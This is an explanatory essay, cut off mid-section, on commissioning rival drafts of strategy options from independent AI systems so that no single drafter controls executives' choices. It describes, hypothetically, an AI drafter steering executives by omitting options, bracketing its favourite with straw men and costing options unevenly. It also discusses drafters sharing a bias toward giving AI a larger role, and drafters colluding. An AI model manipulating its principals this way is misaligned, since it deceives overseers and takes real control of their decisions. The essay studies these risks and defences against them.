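# Commissioning strategy options from several independent AI systems

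## The drafter's control over an executive's choices

A company whose human leaders formally decide but whose AI systems do much of the planning can ask two or more systems to write the courses of action its executives will choose among. The systems work without seeing each other's drafts, and the executives compare the results. This is meant to limit the power of whoever writes the list of options. The idea comes from AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems acting as people intend. It also borrows from political science, which has long studied how a committee chair can settle a vote by choosing what the committee votes on.

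Suppose a manufacturer of industrial pumps owns a foundry that loses €6 million a year. The executives must close it, sell it or automate it, and they ask one AI system for a paper with options, costs and a recommendation. If the system leans towards automation, for whatever reason, it can persuade the executives to choose it without writing a false sentence.

The drafter can leave an option out. A competitor with more orders than its furnaces can fill would pay €5 million for the foundry and take on its staff and its polluted site. If the drafter discusses closure and automation at length but never mentions a sale, everything in the paper is still true, and an executive who does not follow the castings trade has no reason to notice the omission.

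The drafter can surround its favourite option with weak alternatives. If it favours automating the foundry, the paper might also offer closure within ninety days, which would leave the pump lines without castings, and a new foundry on a new site for €120 million. Automation then looks like the sensible middle option. Human officials did this long before AI systems could. Henry Kissinger, the former US national security adviser and secretary of state, described the habit in memoirs that Time excerpted in *CRISIS AND CONFRONTATION* in 1979. He wrote that a government department that has to present options "will present two absurd alternatives as straw men bracketing its preferred option", and that a president who knew nothing could keep the departments happy by always picking Option Two of three. This is one participant's polished recollection, but most people who have sat through budget meetings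 will probably find it plausible.

Or it can cost the options unevenly, which is harder to catch. Closing the foundry costs €35 million in severance and clean-up, with an allowance for overruns, and ends the €6 million annual loss. Automating it costs €30 million in machines and turns the loss into a profit of €2 million, a gain of €8 million a year. The drafter counts the savings from closure over five years and those from automation over ten, and can even give a reason, since the new machines last ten years. To put the two on equal terms, one would count both over ten years. One would also charge automation with €20 million for lost production and retraining, and €15 million for overruns. Leaving interest aside, the ranking flips:

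| Course | Gain over carrying on, as drafted | Gain over carrying on, costed alike |
|---|---|---|
| Close | −€5 million | €25 million |
| Automate | €50 million | €15 million |
| Sell | not listed | €65 million |

A drafter is an AI system, or a person, that writes the strategy options put before executives. An option is a course of action they could adopt, together with its projected costs, benefits and risks. The brief is the question, data, objectives and constraints that the drafter works from. Agenda control is power over an outcome that comes from deciding which options the chooser sees. Uneven costing stretches this definition a little, because the executives do see closure on the list, but only in a version that nobody would choose.

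*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a legislature in which one person makes proposals in sequence, adapting each to the policy left in place by earlier votes. Even though the voters are sophisticated and the proposer cannot commit to future proposals, she gets her favourite outcome in every equilibrium (a stable pattern of play in which nobody gains by acting differently), whatever policy was in force at the start. The result requires a condition on preferences called manipulability, which holds when the range of possible policies is rich, as when there is money to divide.

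The theorem applies only partly to a company, because it concerns a body that votes. A lone chief executive can reject any option that looks worse than leaving the foundry alone. An executive committee or a board is closer to the model. But the pump maker is worse placed than the legislature in one respect, because its executives learn what closing the foundry would cost from the same drafter that chose the options, while the model's voters can work out for themselves what a policy would mean for them.

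### Why an AI drafter raises the stakes

Kissinger's departments favoured different options, and a president could learn something from their disagreement. A company can lose this benefit unintentionally. If the finance, operations and personnel staff all ask the same model what to do about the foundry, all three papers can omit the option of selling it, and the executives may well mistake the agreement for confirmation.

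The model's aims may also differ from the company's in ways that nobody has noticed. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) showed how an ordinary design choice could cause this, without any scheming by the model. It compared optimising an AI adviser for good results in the world with optimising it for good results on the condition that the client follows the advice.

Let *p* be the chance that the executives adopt an option, *V* its value if they do, and *V*₀ the value of carrying on as before. An adviser optimised for results maximises *pV* + (1 − *p*)*V*₀. Whenever *V* is larger than *V*₀, it can raise that sum by persuading the executives, which raises *p*. Drexler expected such an adviser, at a minimum, to distort its assessments of costs, benefits and risks. An adviser optimised for *V* alone gains nothing from persuasion, because *p* is not part of what it maximises. The pump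 maker would have trouble telling the two advisers apart, because their papers look much the same. It also cannot count on the market to supply the honest kind, since Drexler warned that developers competing for users may end up rewarding appeal over value.

Executives seldom have the time or technical knowledge to write their own options. Kissinger said that high office "consumes intellectual capital; it does not create it". Executives can still reject what they are given, but Kissinger also saw that a president who refuses a single agreed recommendation has no workable alternative ready.

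Drexler was more optimistic about this. He argued that strategy usually leaves time to think, and that an AI system good enough to make excellent decisions is good enough to suggest excellent options, so senior people lose little by keeping their authority. Executives in a hurry could still scan the list of "presumably excellent options" and go with their instincts. This depends heavily on the options being excellent. The drafter of a list has the most influence when executives choose from it by instinct, and if one drafter wrote all of it, the executives keep formal authority but little real control. Drexler, though, did not have a single drafter in mind.

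### The proposal

The proposed remedy is to commission rival drafts, which are sets of options written for the same decision by drafters that do not see each other's work. The drafters can be separately developed, which means they run on models trained by different organisations. The pump maker might send the same brief to three such drafters. They can instead be separately instructed, which means they run on the same model but receive different briefs or roles. The pump maker might ask one for the best plan that keeps the foundry, another for the best plan that gets rid of it, and a third for the plan that uses the least cash this year. A company can also combine the two approaches.

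In either form the minimum procedure has four steps.

1. Issue the brief. The company writes down the question, data, objectives and constraints for each drafter, and keeps a record of what each one received.
2. Draft blind. Each drafter produces its options with no access to the other drafts.
3. Disclose. The executives get every draft whole, along with the name of the model and the brief behind it. Nobody merges or trims the drafts first.
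4. Adjudicate. The executives compare the drafts and choose. They can also send questions back, combine options or reject the lot.

Asking one system for ten options instead of three is a weaker safeguard than asking several systems for rival drafts. The longer list can still omit the same option, and one system has still estimated all the costs. With rival drafts, a system that omits an option such as a sale risks another system including it. If one system makes automation look too favorable, executives can compare its figures with those from the others.

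### Drexler's AI services and open agencies

The procedure is close to a scheme that Drexler has refined over many years. Its core idea was that people could get trustworthy answers from several untrustworthy AI systems by having them check one another. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), Drexler recalls a conversation around 1990 in which Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, urged Drexler to publish the idea.

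The 2019 report developed this at length. Drexler argued there against picturing advanced AI as one mind with goals of its own, and proposed "comprehensive AI services" instead: a large collection of systems that each perform bounded tasks, including the task of building further systems. With AI in that form, people can treat a plan as engineers treat any complex design. They seek several proposals and compare them, send them out for independent review, and appoint a team to attack them. Drexler noted that every one of these measures depends on having contributors who really are independent, and recommended using diverse, "implicitly competing" systems to propose answers and diverse critics to weed out bad ones. (Whether such systems might collude is a question that Drexler treats separately.)

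Drexler also argued that because people's preferences rarely reduce to one number, an adviser should offer options with different mixes of cost, benefit and risk, and judge them by the Pareto criterion. This eliminates an option only if another is at least as good on every count and better on at least one. In the foundry case, the test would probably eliminate the ninety-day closure and the €120 million rebuild. It would not reveal that a sale was missing, because it compares only the options on the list, and the uneven costings would distort its results, because it uses the figures as given. A second drafter can help most with these two problems.

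Drexler's 2023 post *The Open Agency Model* adapted the scheme to large language models, which had since arrived. An "open agency" is an arrangement of roles rather than a single opaque agent that plans and acts by itself. People give goals as prompts to diverse generative models, which return diverse plans, most of which are discarded. Independent mechanisms compare and evaluate the plans. Task-specific agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, while monitors report on progress and trigger revisions. Drexler was thinking of factories and drug development, but noted that the same pattern suits mundane work such as planning a trip.

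Drexler cautions that his model describes roles and relationships, and that a large, capable AI system could fill any or all of the roles. On that reading, separately instructed drafters qualify. But the 2019 report treats diversity among the AI systems themselves as essential to any independent check, which favours separately developed drafters. Drexler does not say how much diversity a different prompt can produce, and that is a question for measurement more than for argument.

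The 2023 post also left some readers unsure who chooses. In the discussion beneath it, one defender thought a model of the users' preferences could do the evaluation, while another reader had assumed that people would answer each query. In the 2025 essay's clearer account, models compete to propose plans, and humans choose among them with advice from other AI systems that compete to point out problems. Drexler keeps that division in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later synthesis, and traces it to ordinary institutions, in which planning teams generate alternatives and decision-makers choose. The approach has also reached readers beyond safety researchers. Clark (2026) presented it in the AI newsletter *Import AI 441* as a shift from singular systems to an ecology.

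Drexler argues from how organisations already work and from the structure of the tasks, not from trials in which executives chose better with several drafts than with one. A reader of *The Open Agency Model* asked what the scheme adds to giving an organisation AI tools and letting it decide how to use them. For the pump maker, a fair answer is that its departments, left to themselves, could easily all end up using the same model, and nobody would have arranged for blind drafting or full disclosure.

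### Three doubts

The foundry's executives could follow all four steps and still never hear about the buyer. One reason is that models from different developers may have learned from much the same text and may overlook the same things. The executives would then have several papers that agree, and would feel surer than a single paper would have made them. Others had raised a version of this worry, arguing that highly capable general agents with shared knowledge and objectives would converge until several were worth no more than one. Drexler acknowledged the worry but replied that developers of task-focused services would naturally produce diverse systems. That is a prediction about what developers will build and what companies will buy, and it could be wrong.

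Shared suppliers can make the AI systems less independent, because two products with different names can run on the same underlying model. Even drafters with no technology in common will read the same brief. If the company's files never mention a competitor's interest, changing the model will not supply that information.

The last doubt is whether judging several papers takes too much computing and too much of the executives' time. One reader who defended Drexler's model guessed that it would need 10 to 20 times as much computing as a single system, which would cost little compared with a €35 million closure. The executives' time is the bigger problem. They turned to an AI drafter because they were short of time, and they now have three papers, built on different assumptions, to reconcile. They may ask another AI system to condense the papers to one page, but that system would then have agenda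 control, because it would decide which options they see.

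## How a second draft limits the first drafter

Executives who reject a lone drafter's plan usually fall back on what the company is already doing. If they have a second draft, they can choose that instead, so the first drafter has to offer something at least as good. How much this helps depends on the second drafter's goals.

### One budget, several drafters

In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) modelled a proposer with no rivals. They had in mind local votes on public spending in the United States, where, for example, a school superintendent proposes a budget that voters can only approve or reject. If they reject it, spending reverts to a level that the law sets in advance. The superintendent knows what the voters want and seeks the largest budget possible, perhaps sincerely believing that the schools need it. The voters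 compare the proposal with the fallback, because their own preferred budget is not on the ballot.

Suppose the pump maker is deciding how much to spend on automating its assembly lines. If the executives could see every possible plan, they would spend €20 million. Each plan's number is how many millions of euros it lies above or below that amount, so €20 million is 0. If the executives reject what they are offered, last year's budget of €14 million stands, which is −6. They dislike overspending and underspending equally.

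A lone AI drafter whose ideal is 8, or €28 million, now proposes a plan. The executives would refuse 8 because it is further from 0 than −6 is. They would accept 6 if we assume, as Romer and Rosenthal do of their voters, that people say yes when they are indifferent. The company therefore spends €26 million, €6 million more than its executives wanted.

The drafter's power depends on the fallback. If rejection left the firm at −2, the same drafter could get only 2, and if it left the firm at −8 or worse, the drafter could get its full 8. Romer and Rosenthal concluded from this that zero-base budgeting, a reform meant to restrain spending by making every government programme justify its budget from nothing, could increase spending instead, because legislators would approve a large budget to keep an important programme from ending.

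Their voters know what the fallback is, and the proposer cannot change it. The pump maker's drafter has more freedom because it also describes what would happen if the company did nothing. If it can make last year's budget look as bad as −8, the executives will accept 8.

Romer and Rosenthal ended by asking whether competition between proposers would bring the result close to what the median voter wants or leave some of the monopoly power in place. Either can happen on this line.

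If the company adds a second drafter whose ideal is 5, that drafter offers 5, which the executives prefer to 6. The first drafter could win them back only by offering less than 5, which it likes even less, so the outcome is 5. (If both drafters offered 3, neither could raise the outcome alone, but 5 is the outcome furthest from 0 that this pair can sustain.) The second drafter would have got 5 accepted by itself, so the company gained by finding a less biased drafter, and keeping the first one added nothing.

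If a drafter at −3 replaces the one at 8, and the drafter at 5 still offers 5, the executives will prefer −3. The drafter at 5 does better to offer 2.9. Its rival's best reply is then about −2.8, and the offers keep moving closer until both are 0. Neither drafter wants 0, but each prefers it to an option on the other's side of 0.

| Drafters' ideals | Outcome if each expects rivals | Outcome if each believes it is alone |
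|---|---|---|
| 8 | – | 6 |
| 8 and 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 and −3 | 0 | −3 |

The spread of the drafters' biases around the executives' aims matters more than the number of drafters. Five drafters that are all biased toward overspending do no better than two, but two drafters biased in opposite directions can remove the bias altogether.

The last column matters for a company that commissions drafts blind. A drafter that believes it is alone has no reason to compromise, so the one at 5 writes 5, the one at −3 writes −3, and the executives choose −3. That is better than 5 but worse than 0. Blind drafting can still produce the better result, because a drafter can know that it has rivals and guess what they want without reading their work. The company could mention the rivals in the brief.

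All of this assumes that the executives can see for themselves where each plan lies on the line.

### Competition among misaligned models

In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) studied a harder case, in which the AI systems know things that the user does not. The researchers asked when competition among the systems can serve the user as well as a single perfectly aligned model would, even though none of them shares the user's goals.

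In their game, each AI provider first fixes a conversation rule, which determines how its model will respond to anything the user says. Providers do this in practice by training and releasing a model. Each provider cares about what the user does and chooses its rule with that in mind. The user learns the rules and decides how to question the models. Then a particular case comes up, and the user talks to each model privately for a set number of rounds, revises their beliefs, and acts. The results are about the equilibria of this game among the providers.

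The central condition is that some weighted average of the providers' goals comes close to the user's own. Write *u*(*a*, *y*) for the value to the user of taking action *a* when the state of the world is *y*, and *U*₁ to *U*ₖ for the same thing as each of *k* providers values it. There must be weights *w*₁ to *w*ₖ, none negative and adding up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that for every action and every state

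|*w*₁*U*₁(*a*, *y*) + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ *ε*

The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the providers' goals, and *ε* is the largest gap between the user's goals and the closest average. *ε* can be small even if no single provider's goals are close to the user's.

The assembly budget illustrates the condition. Suppose everyone's loss grows with the square of the distance from their ideal. With a weight of 3/8 on the drafter at 5 and 5/8 on the drafter at −3, the average of their goals is −*x*² − 15, where *x* is the plan. This is the executives' own goal minus a constant, so the condition holds exactly. With drafters at 5 and 8, no weights satisfy the condition, because every weighted average of their goals peaks between 5 and 8, while the executives' goal peaks at 0.

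The paper's example is a doctor who consults several diagnostic models, each sponsored by a drug company. Every model favours better treatment but also its sponsor's drug. Suppose there are four sponsors with one drug each, and each model adds *b* to the value of prescribing its sponsor's drug. In the simple average of the four models, every drug gains the same *b*/4, so the average ranks the drugs exactly as the doctor would.

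This works because each drug has one maker and all the makers take part. If the best treatment is exercise, which has no sponsor, the drugs keep an advantage of *b*/4 over it, and the paper's guarantee weakens by that amount. The advantage shrinks as more sponsors join.

In the proof that competition then helps the user, one provider in an arbitrary equilibrium switches to the rule that a perfectly aligned model would use. The user would now do at least as well as with such a model. But no provider gains by switching in equilibrium, so the sum of the providers' gains, weighted as in the average, is at most zero. That sum is within 2*ε* of the user's own gain, so the user would gain at most 2*ε* from the switch. The user must therefore already be doing nearly as well as with an aligned model. The argument requires the outcome to be the same whichever provider switches.

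Collina and colleagues prove three versions of this, which differ in what the user must do. The first is for an ideal user, who questions the models in the best possible way and draws the right conclusions from every answer. If a perfectly aligned model could teach this user which action is best, then in every equilibrium the user does at most 2*ε* worse than with that model.

Few executives reason like that. The second version has a simpler user, who honestly estimates the value of every option in each round, then makes a final choice with some randomness, favouring the options that look better. It also requires the user's knowledge to overlap with the models', so that learning one makes the other less valuable. The user's decision then falls short of the best that all the information allows by at most 2*ε*, plus a small loss from the randomness and an allowance for errors in the estimates.

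That further allowance could be large. By the paper's formulas, it would take about 180 trillion rounds of conversation to guarantee, with 95% reliability, that the user's estimates for three options are within a tenth of the full scale. This is a worst-case figure, and real conversations would probably settle far sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will settle in a practical amount of time.

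In the third version, the user evaluates all the models in advance, works out which would give the best results on average, and consults only that one. This version needs no assumption about information, and the user again does as well as with a perfectly aligned model, less 2*ε*. Collina and colleagues compare this to an employer who signs a contract with one provider after a trial period. The result counts slightly against commissioning rival drafts, because the guarantee with the fewest assumptions applies to a company that makes suppliers compete for the contract and then commissions one draft at a time. But such a company has to know how good its decisions would be with each supplier, and a trial period can't reveal that for foundry closures, which are too rare and whose results take too long to arrive.

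### Evidence for the condition

Collina and colleagues also tested whether an average of several misaligned models can come closer to a person's values than any one of them. In the first test, they had the language model GPT-4.1 mini score 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset as an ordinary person with common sense would, and treated those scores as the user's values. They had another model reword the prompt in 100 ways, and treated each rewording as a separate, imperfectly aligned AI. The mean squared error of the best weighted average of the 100 was about 52% lower than that of the best single one.

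The second test used MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, and the target was the average rating by real viewers. The best weighted average reduced the error by about 71%, but a plain average of all 100 versions was worse than the best single version.

The third test used OpinionQA, which combines Americans' answers to Pew Research surveys with the answers of nine language models. The sample was 50 respondents from each of four surveys. The best combination of models consistently matched people more closely than the best single model, and the error generally fell as the number of models grew.

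The percentages make the case look stronger than it is. In the ETHICS test, the "user" and the 100 "AIs" were one model with nearly the same prompt, so the user was unlikely to fall far outside their range. However, the researchers got similar results on ETHICS and MovieLens with six quite different starting prompts, such as a utilitarian and a legal analyst. They also measured average error, while the theorems need the gap to be small for every action in every state. The MovieLens and OpinionQA tests are better evidence because real people supplied the target, although liking a film is very different from deciding what to do with a foundry.

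In all three tests the researchers fitted the weights to known answers, which executives do not have. The theorems do not require the user to know the weights, because they rely on competition among the providers instead. But an executive who takes the mean of three cost estimates is using only the plain average, which did poorly.

Three drafters are also very few if the company is relying on their errors to cancel by chance. Collina and colleagues give a formula for how many models would be enough if each model's goals were the user's plus independent random noise. For three options, ten possible states of the world, a gap of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 95% confidence, the formula gives 355 models. A company with three drafters needs drafters whose biases systematically oppose one another, as the drug companies' biases do.

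Having just a few providers did help in the paper's simulations of the competition itself, which used the third version of the game with at most six providers. The user never did worse than the theory predicted and often did much better. Adding a second provider usually brought a significant gain. The decision problems were tiny, with three to nine actions, and the providers played as the theory prescribes.

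### Older results on competing informants

Economists studying rival advisers have reached similar conclusions about opposed interests by several routes. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, considered advisers who can withhold facts but cannot forge them. A decision maker who knows what the adviser wants, and which facts to ask about, may not need a second adviser, because they can assume that any fact the adviser withholds is unfavorable to the adviser's case. A decision maker without that knowledge generally cannot rely on competition between advisers to bring the facts out. The most relevant exception is when the advisers' interests are sufficiently opposed. Competition can then make up for the decision maker's ignorance, because one adviser would like to reveal whatever the other would like to hide.

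That is encouraging for executives who do not follow the castings trade. But much of a strategy paper consists of forecasts, such as how much automation will save, and no one can check those at the time.

Economists call statements "cheap talk" when the speaker can make them without penalty and the listener cannot verify them. *A model of expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) analyzes a decision maker who hears cheap talk from two perfectly informed experts in turn. If both experts are biased in the same direction, consulting both is never beneficial, just as the drafter at 8 added nothing to the drafter at 5 in the assembly budget. If they are biased in opposite directions, consulting both is always beneficial, and a debate with a chance of rebuttal can even bring out the whole truth.

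An earlier version of the paper adds that a "cabinet of extremists" has no value. In the line example, a rival at −30 would have helped as much as one at −3, because the executives could see where each plan lay and the rivals had to bid for their approval. But when executives have to take the drafters' word for where a plan lies, they cannot learn much from a drafter that would say almost anything.

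A single budget figure is also an unusually simple decision because it has only one dimension. *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) showed that when a decision has more than one dimension, several advisers can generally reveal everything, however large their conflict of interest. Suppose the pump maker has two plants. One drafter wants to overspend but agrees with the executives on how to divide the money between the plants, while the other wants to favour the northern plant but agrees on the total. The executives can rely on the first for the division and on the second for the total. An earlier version of the paper gives a sufficient condition for a standard case with simultaneous reports, which is that the advisers' ideal points are linearly independent. Roughly, the advisers must pull in different directions, though not necessarily opposite ones. The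 method fails if both drafters just want to overspend.

The advisers in these models already have their information. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, asked how to get people to look for it. Their argument applies when an organisation can reward investigators only according to the decision that follows, not for the evidence itself. A neutral investigator who finds good evidence for both sides leaves the decision unchanged, and so earns no more than one who finds nothing. If two advocates each argue one side, both have a reason to keep looking. AI drafters do not work for bonuses, so the argument applies to them only loosely. But a drafter told to find the best way of getting rid of the foundry would probably search harder for a buyer than one told to be balanced.

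Collina and colleagues build most directly on work by the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica, who studied rivals that commit in advance to what they will reveal. If each rival is free enough in what it can disclose, any of them can add to what the decision maker learns and none can take away what another has revealed, so competition tends to bring out more information. Full disclosure by everyone is always one equilibrium, since one rival withholding information changes nothing. But rivals are free enough only if they can fit their disclosures around each other's, and drafters who cannot see each other's work could do that only by guessing.

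Some laboratory evidence supports the general idea. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Wu and Ye compared people who tried to persuade a decision maker on their own with pairs who did so in turn and in public. The pairs revealed more in total.

### Where the guarantee fails

The convex hull condition can fail completely if all the drafters lean the same way. Suppose that every AI drafter favours plans that give AI a larger role in the company, and overvalues them by an amount *b*. In the drug example, averaging spread the bonuses out because each model favoured a different drug, but here every bonus goes to the same plans, so the average includes all of *b* however many drafters the company adds. If *b* is worth €10 million to the pump maker, its executives could, under the theory, end up with a plan €10 million worse than the best one. The company could instruct one drafter to plan for as little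 AI as possible, although this may not change what the underlying model favours. Whether today's models share such leanings is an empirical question.

Providers also have to know that they are competing. Collina and colleagues show this with a judge who hears a prosecutor and a defence lawyer in a case where the accused has a 2/3 probability of being guilty. Each lawyer decides what to reveal as if the other did not exist. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict without further information. The defence lawyer reveals just enough to make acquittal reasonable every time the accused is innocent and half the time the accused is guilty. The judge then reaches the right verdict in two cases out of three, which is no better than convicting everyone without hearing either lawyer. If the lawyers took each other into account, the judge would get every case right in equilibrium.

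This is a serious difficulty for a single company, because the strategic players in the theory are mainly the providers, who set their models' behaviour long before the pump maker writes a brief. Providers will respond to what customers in general do, not to one company. If most customers consult one model and take its advice, providers have little reason to train their models to compete with other drafters, and a company that commissions three drafts may find that each model wrote as if it were the only one. Telling the models about one another in the brief could help, but only if they can reason about rivals and adjust to them.

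The theorems also assume that providers commit to a rule. Releasing a model with fixed weights comes close to such a commitment today. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that cheap talk may become the better description as AI agents start to remember and adapt between sessions. The executives would then face the situation in Krishna and Morgan's two-expert model, where a second drafter biased in the same direction would not help.

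An equilibrium only rules out gains that one provider could make by acting alone, so the guarantee does not protect against collusion. Even drafters with opposed biases could trade favours, for example if one cared mostly about the foundry and the other mostly about the assembly lines.

Above all, the user has to understand the drafters. The first version of the theorem assumes that the user knows every provider's rule and draws the correct inference from every answer. Executives reading three strategy papers in one evening will fall short of that. In the assembly budget example, if they mistake a plan at 5 for a plan at 1, they will prefer it to an honestly presented plan at 2, and the drafter that best disguises its plan will win.

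## Different developers and different instructions as sources of variety

A second draft helps executives only if it contains something the first one lacks. That might come from using AI systems from different developers, which were trained differently, or from giving the systems different instructions.

The pump maker can change a brief in several ways. It can set a different objective, such as keeping the most jobs. It can assign a role, such as the finance director or a competitor looking for acquisitions. It can add a constraint, such as a €10 million limit on spending. Or it can assign a position, such as by asking for the strongest argument for getting rid of the foundry. Assigning a position takes the most work because someone at the company has to think of it first.

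The best evidence would be a count of the distinct options in strategy papers that rival drafters wrote for real companies. The closest research covers choices between two strategies, a business simulation, and long lists of product ideas.

### What different models recommend

Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (*Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, Harvard Business Review, 2026) asked seven models to choose between opposing strategies. The models were ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Mistral, and GPT-5 through its API. The researchers gave each model seven choices, such as whether to centralise or decentralise and whether to compete or collaborate, and repeated each choice 50 times.

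On most of the tensions, the models clustered on the same side. Nearly all recommended differentiated products over low-cost ones, technology that helps workers over technology that replaces them, and long-term over short-term performance. They showed real variation on only one tension, between exploring new markets and exploiting the existing business.

If the pump maker asked three of these models whether to automate its foundry, all three might well recommend keeping the workers and buying them better tools. That could be good advice, but the agreement would add little to one model's answer. Competition between drafters also helps least when they share a leaning.

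An even split is not obviously the right standard, though, because differentiation may be better advice when the model knows nothing about the company, and seven sensible consultants might agree on it too. It is more worrying that the advice changed so little when the researchers added information. In over 15,000 trials with ChatGPT, they described the company as a multinational, a technology start-up, a bank, a healthcare provider or a nonprofit, with detail ranging from a phrase to a full account. On average this shifted the share of biased answers by only 11%, sometimes up and sometimes down. Romasanta and colleagues point out that Walmart and Costco built their businesses on low costs, so there must be companies for which the models' usual answer is wrong.

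The researchers varied the prompt in over 15,000 further trials. They told the model that it was the manager, demanded pros and cons, promised it a reward, and reversed the order of the options. On differentiation and on helping workers, no variation reduced the biased share by as much as 2%. On the other five tensions, answers typically moved by 22%, again in either direction, mostly because of option order. Swapping the two options made the favoured answer 19% less likely. A company could therefore get two different recommendations for the foundry from one model merely by listing closure before automation in one brief and after it in the other.

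Choosing between two labels is a weak test of strategy. Allen and McDonald (2026), in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, had 34 models run a fictional battery maker for eight simulated years in Back Bay Battery, an exercise common in business schools. Each year the player sets prices, forecasts sales and divides a limited research budget between an established battery, which initially brings in about 80% of revenue, and a new technology, which brings in the rest. Sales of the established battery fall around the fourth year. Sales of the new technology can grow very fast, but only after several years of steady investment. The researchers masked identifying details so that the models would not recognise the exercise, and scored each run on total profit, total revenue and final-year revenue from the new technology, weighted equally.

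OpenAI's o3-mini did best, followed by o4-mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. All four beat the average of 249 MBA students. But GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, which the same three companies released in mid-to-late 2025, scored below both the earlier models and the students. Allen and McDonald attribute part of the decline to a systematic bias toward the core business. The frontier models of that period tended to earn high profits while investing too little in the old battery's replacement.

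A company that commissioned drafts from the three newest models would have used three developers whose models shared the same blind spot. It might have found more variety by adding an older model from any one of them. This is a single simulation, and its scoring rewards a bet on the new technology, although nobody told the models which of the three outcomes to pursue. The developers have also released newer models since. But the simulation shows that models from separate companies can shift in the same direction at about the same time.

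The two studies also seem to conflict. ChatGPT recommended exploration and the long term when Romasanta and colleagues asked it to choose, while GPT-5 put the battery maker's money into the old product. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but executives would be wise to compare how drafts allocate money, since three drafts can all recommend long-term thinking and still fund very different things.

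### Similarity in open-ended writing

A drafter has to come up with options as well as choose between them. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of whether different models come up with the same answers. The researchers gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests from real users' conversations, such as writing a motto or a product description, and collected 50 answers from each model to each request.

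Jiang and colleagues compared the answers using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two lists and gives a score near 1 for almost identical texts and near 0 for unrelated ones. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity of its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between pairs of different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Changing the model therefore made the answers only a little less alike than asking the same model again. They warned that combining several models may not produce real diversity.

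Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, replied that these scores are less alarming than they look. The scores were originally compared with those of answers to unrelated requests, which are about 0.11. But two answers to the same request share a topic, a length and a tone even when their ideas differ. One of the requests was for a metaphor about time, and an answer that calls time a river will resemble one that calls it a thief. Schaeffer and colleagues found that such pairs typically score 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20% to 32% of them score above 0.8, the level that was supposed to indicate convergence. The original answers passed that level two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. In a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues describe the unrelated pairs as only a reference for the scale.

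For a company buying drafts, counting ideas is more useful than scoring similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer Google, Anthropic and OpenAI models, and had a language model record what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of all answers and in 85% of those that offered a single metaphor. At the 85% rate, three independent drafts would all contain the river and nothing else about 62% of the time.

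Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, and people have compared it to a river since antiquity. Neither team had a usable set of human answers, so nobody knows whether people's answers would vary more. Still, the labelling model found 144 different comparisons in the original study's data, most of them rare. If selling the foundry is a similarly rare answer, the models can produce it, but a company that orders three drafts from the same brief will probably not see it.

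### Mixing developers against changing the prompt

*Artificial Hivemind* did not test whether a company gains more from a new model or a new prompt. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) tried both on one task, inventing products for college students that would sell for under $50. Their human benchmark was 200 ideas from MBA students who took an innovation course in 2021, before such AI tools were common. They measured diversity as one minus the average cosine similarity between ideas, so higher scores mean more variety.

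| Source of 100 ideas | Diversity |
|---|---|
| MBA students (200 ideas) | 0.773 |
| Four developers' models, mixed equally | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o, with varied personas | 0.757 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, the most varied single model | 0.756 |
| GPT-4o, with varied design constraints | 0.735 |
| GPT-4o, told to draft ideas and then diversify them | 0.698 |
| GPT-4o, with varied Shakespeare sonnets | 0.686 |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 0.679 |
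| GPT-4o, plain prompt, temperature 0 | 0.618 |
| GPT-4o, one idea per separate session | 0.452 |

The mixed pool drew on GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro 2.0, DeepSeek R1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5. It was statistically indistinguishable from the students, but this is weak evidence for using several developers because the pool scored only 0.007 higher than its best member, a difference within the margin of error. The four models averaged about 0.736 separately, so mixing them added roughly 0.03 to what a company could expect from picking one at random. Much of the benefit is protection against choosing a poor model. One model that Terwiesch and colleagues tested, o3-mini, scored 0.495 because it kept proposing desk organisers, and a company that relied on it alone would have had no way of noticing.

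Changing the prompt made a larger difference. GPT-4o was unremarkable in this test, but giving it personas, such as a nursing student who works night shifts, raised its score by 0.078, almost to the level of the four-developer pool. Constraints also helped, such as requiring the product to fold flat into an envelope. The sonnets hardly helped, which suggests that an instruction has to bear on the task. Raising the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choices, from 0 to the usual setting of 1 increased the score from 0.618 to 0.679. Higher settings often produced nonsense.

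The bottom row of the table shows a risk of blind drafting. GPT-4o repeated ideas more often when it wrote each one in a fresh session than when it wrote a hundred in one long list, where it could see what it had already proposed and avoid some repetition. Rival drafters are deliberately kept in separate sessions, so if they also share a model and a brief, the company may get less variety than if it had asked one drafter for a longer list.

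A longer list also has limits. Terwiesch and colleagues measured how far each student idea lay from the nearest GPT-4o idea. As they expanded the GPT-4o pool from 100 ideas to 1,000, the average distance fell from 0.546 to 0.478 and was still falling at the end. The student idea farthest from the pool remained 0.711 away. A thousand options for a foundry would be too many for an executive to read.

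### Counting options by meaning

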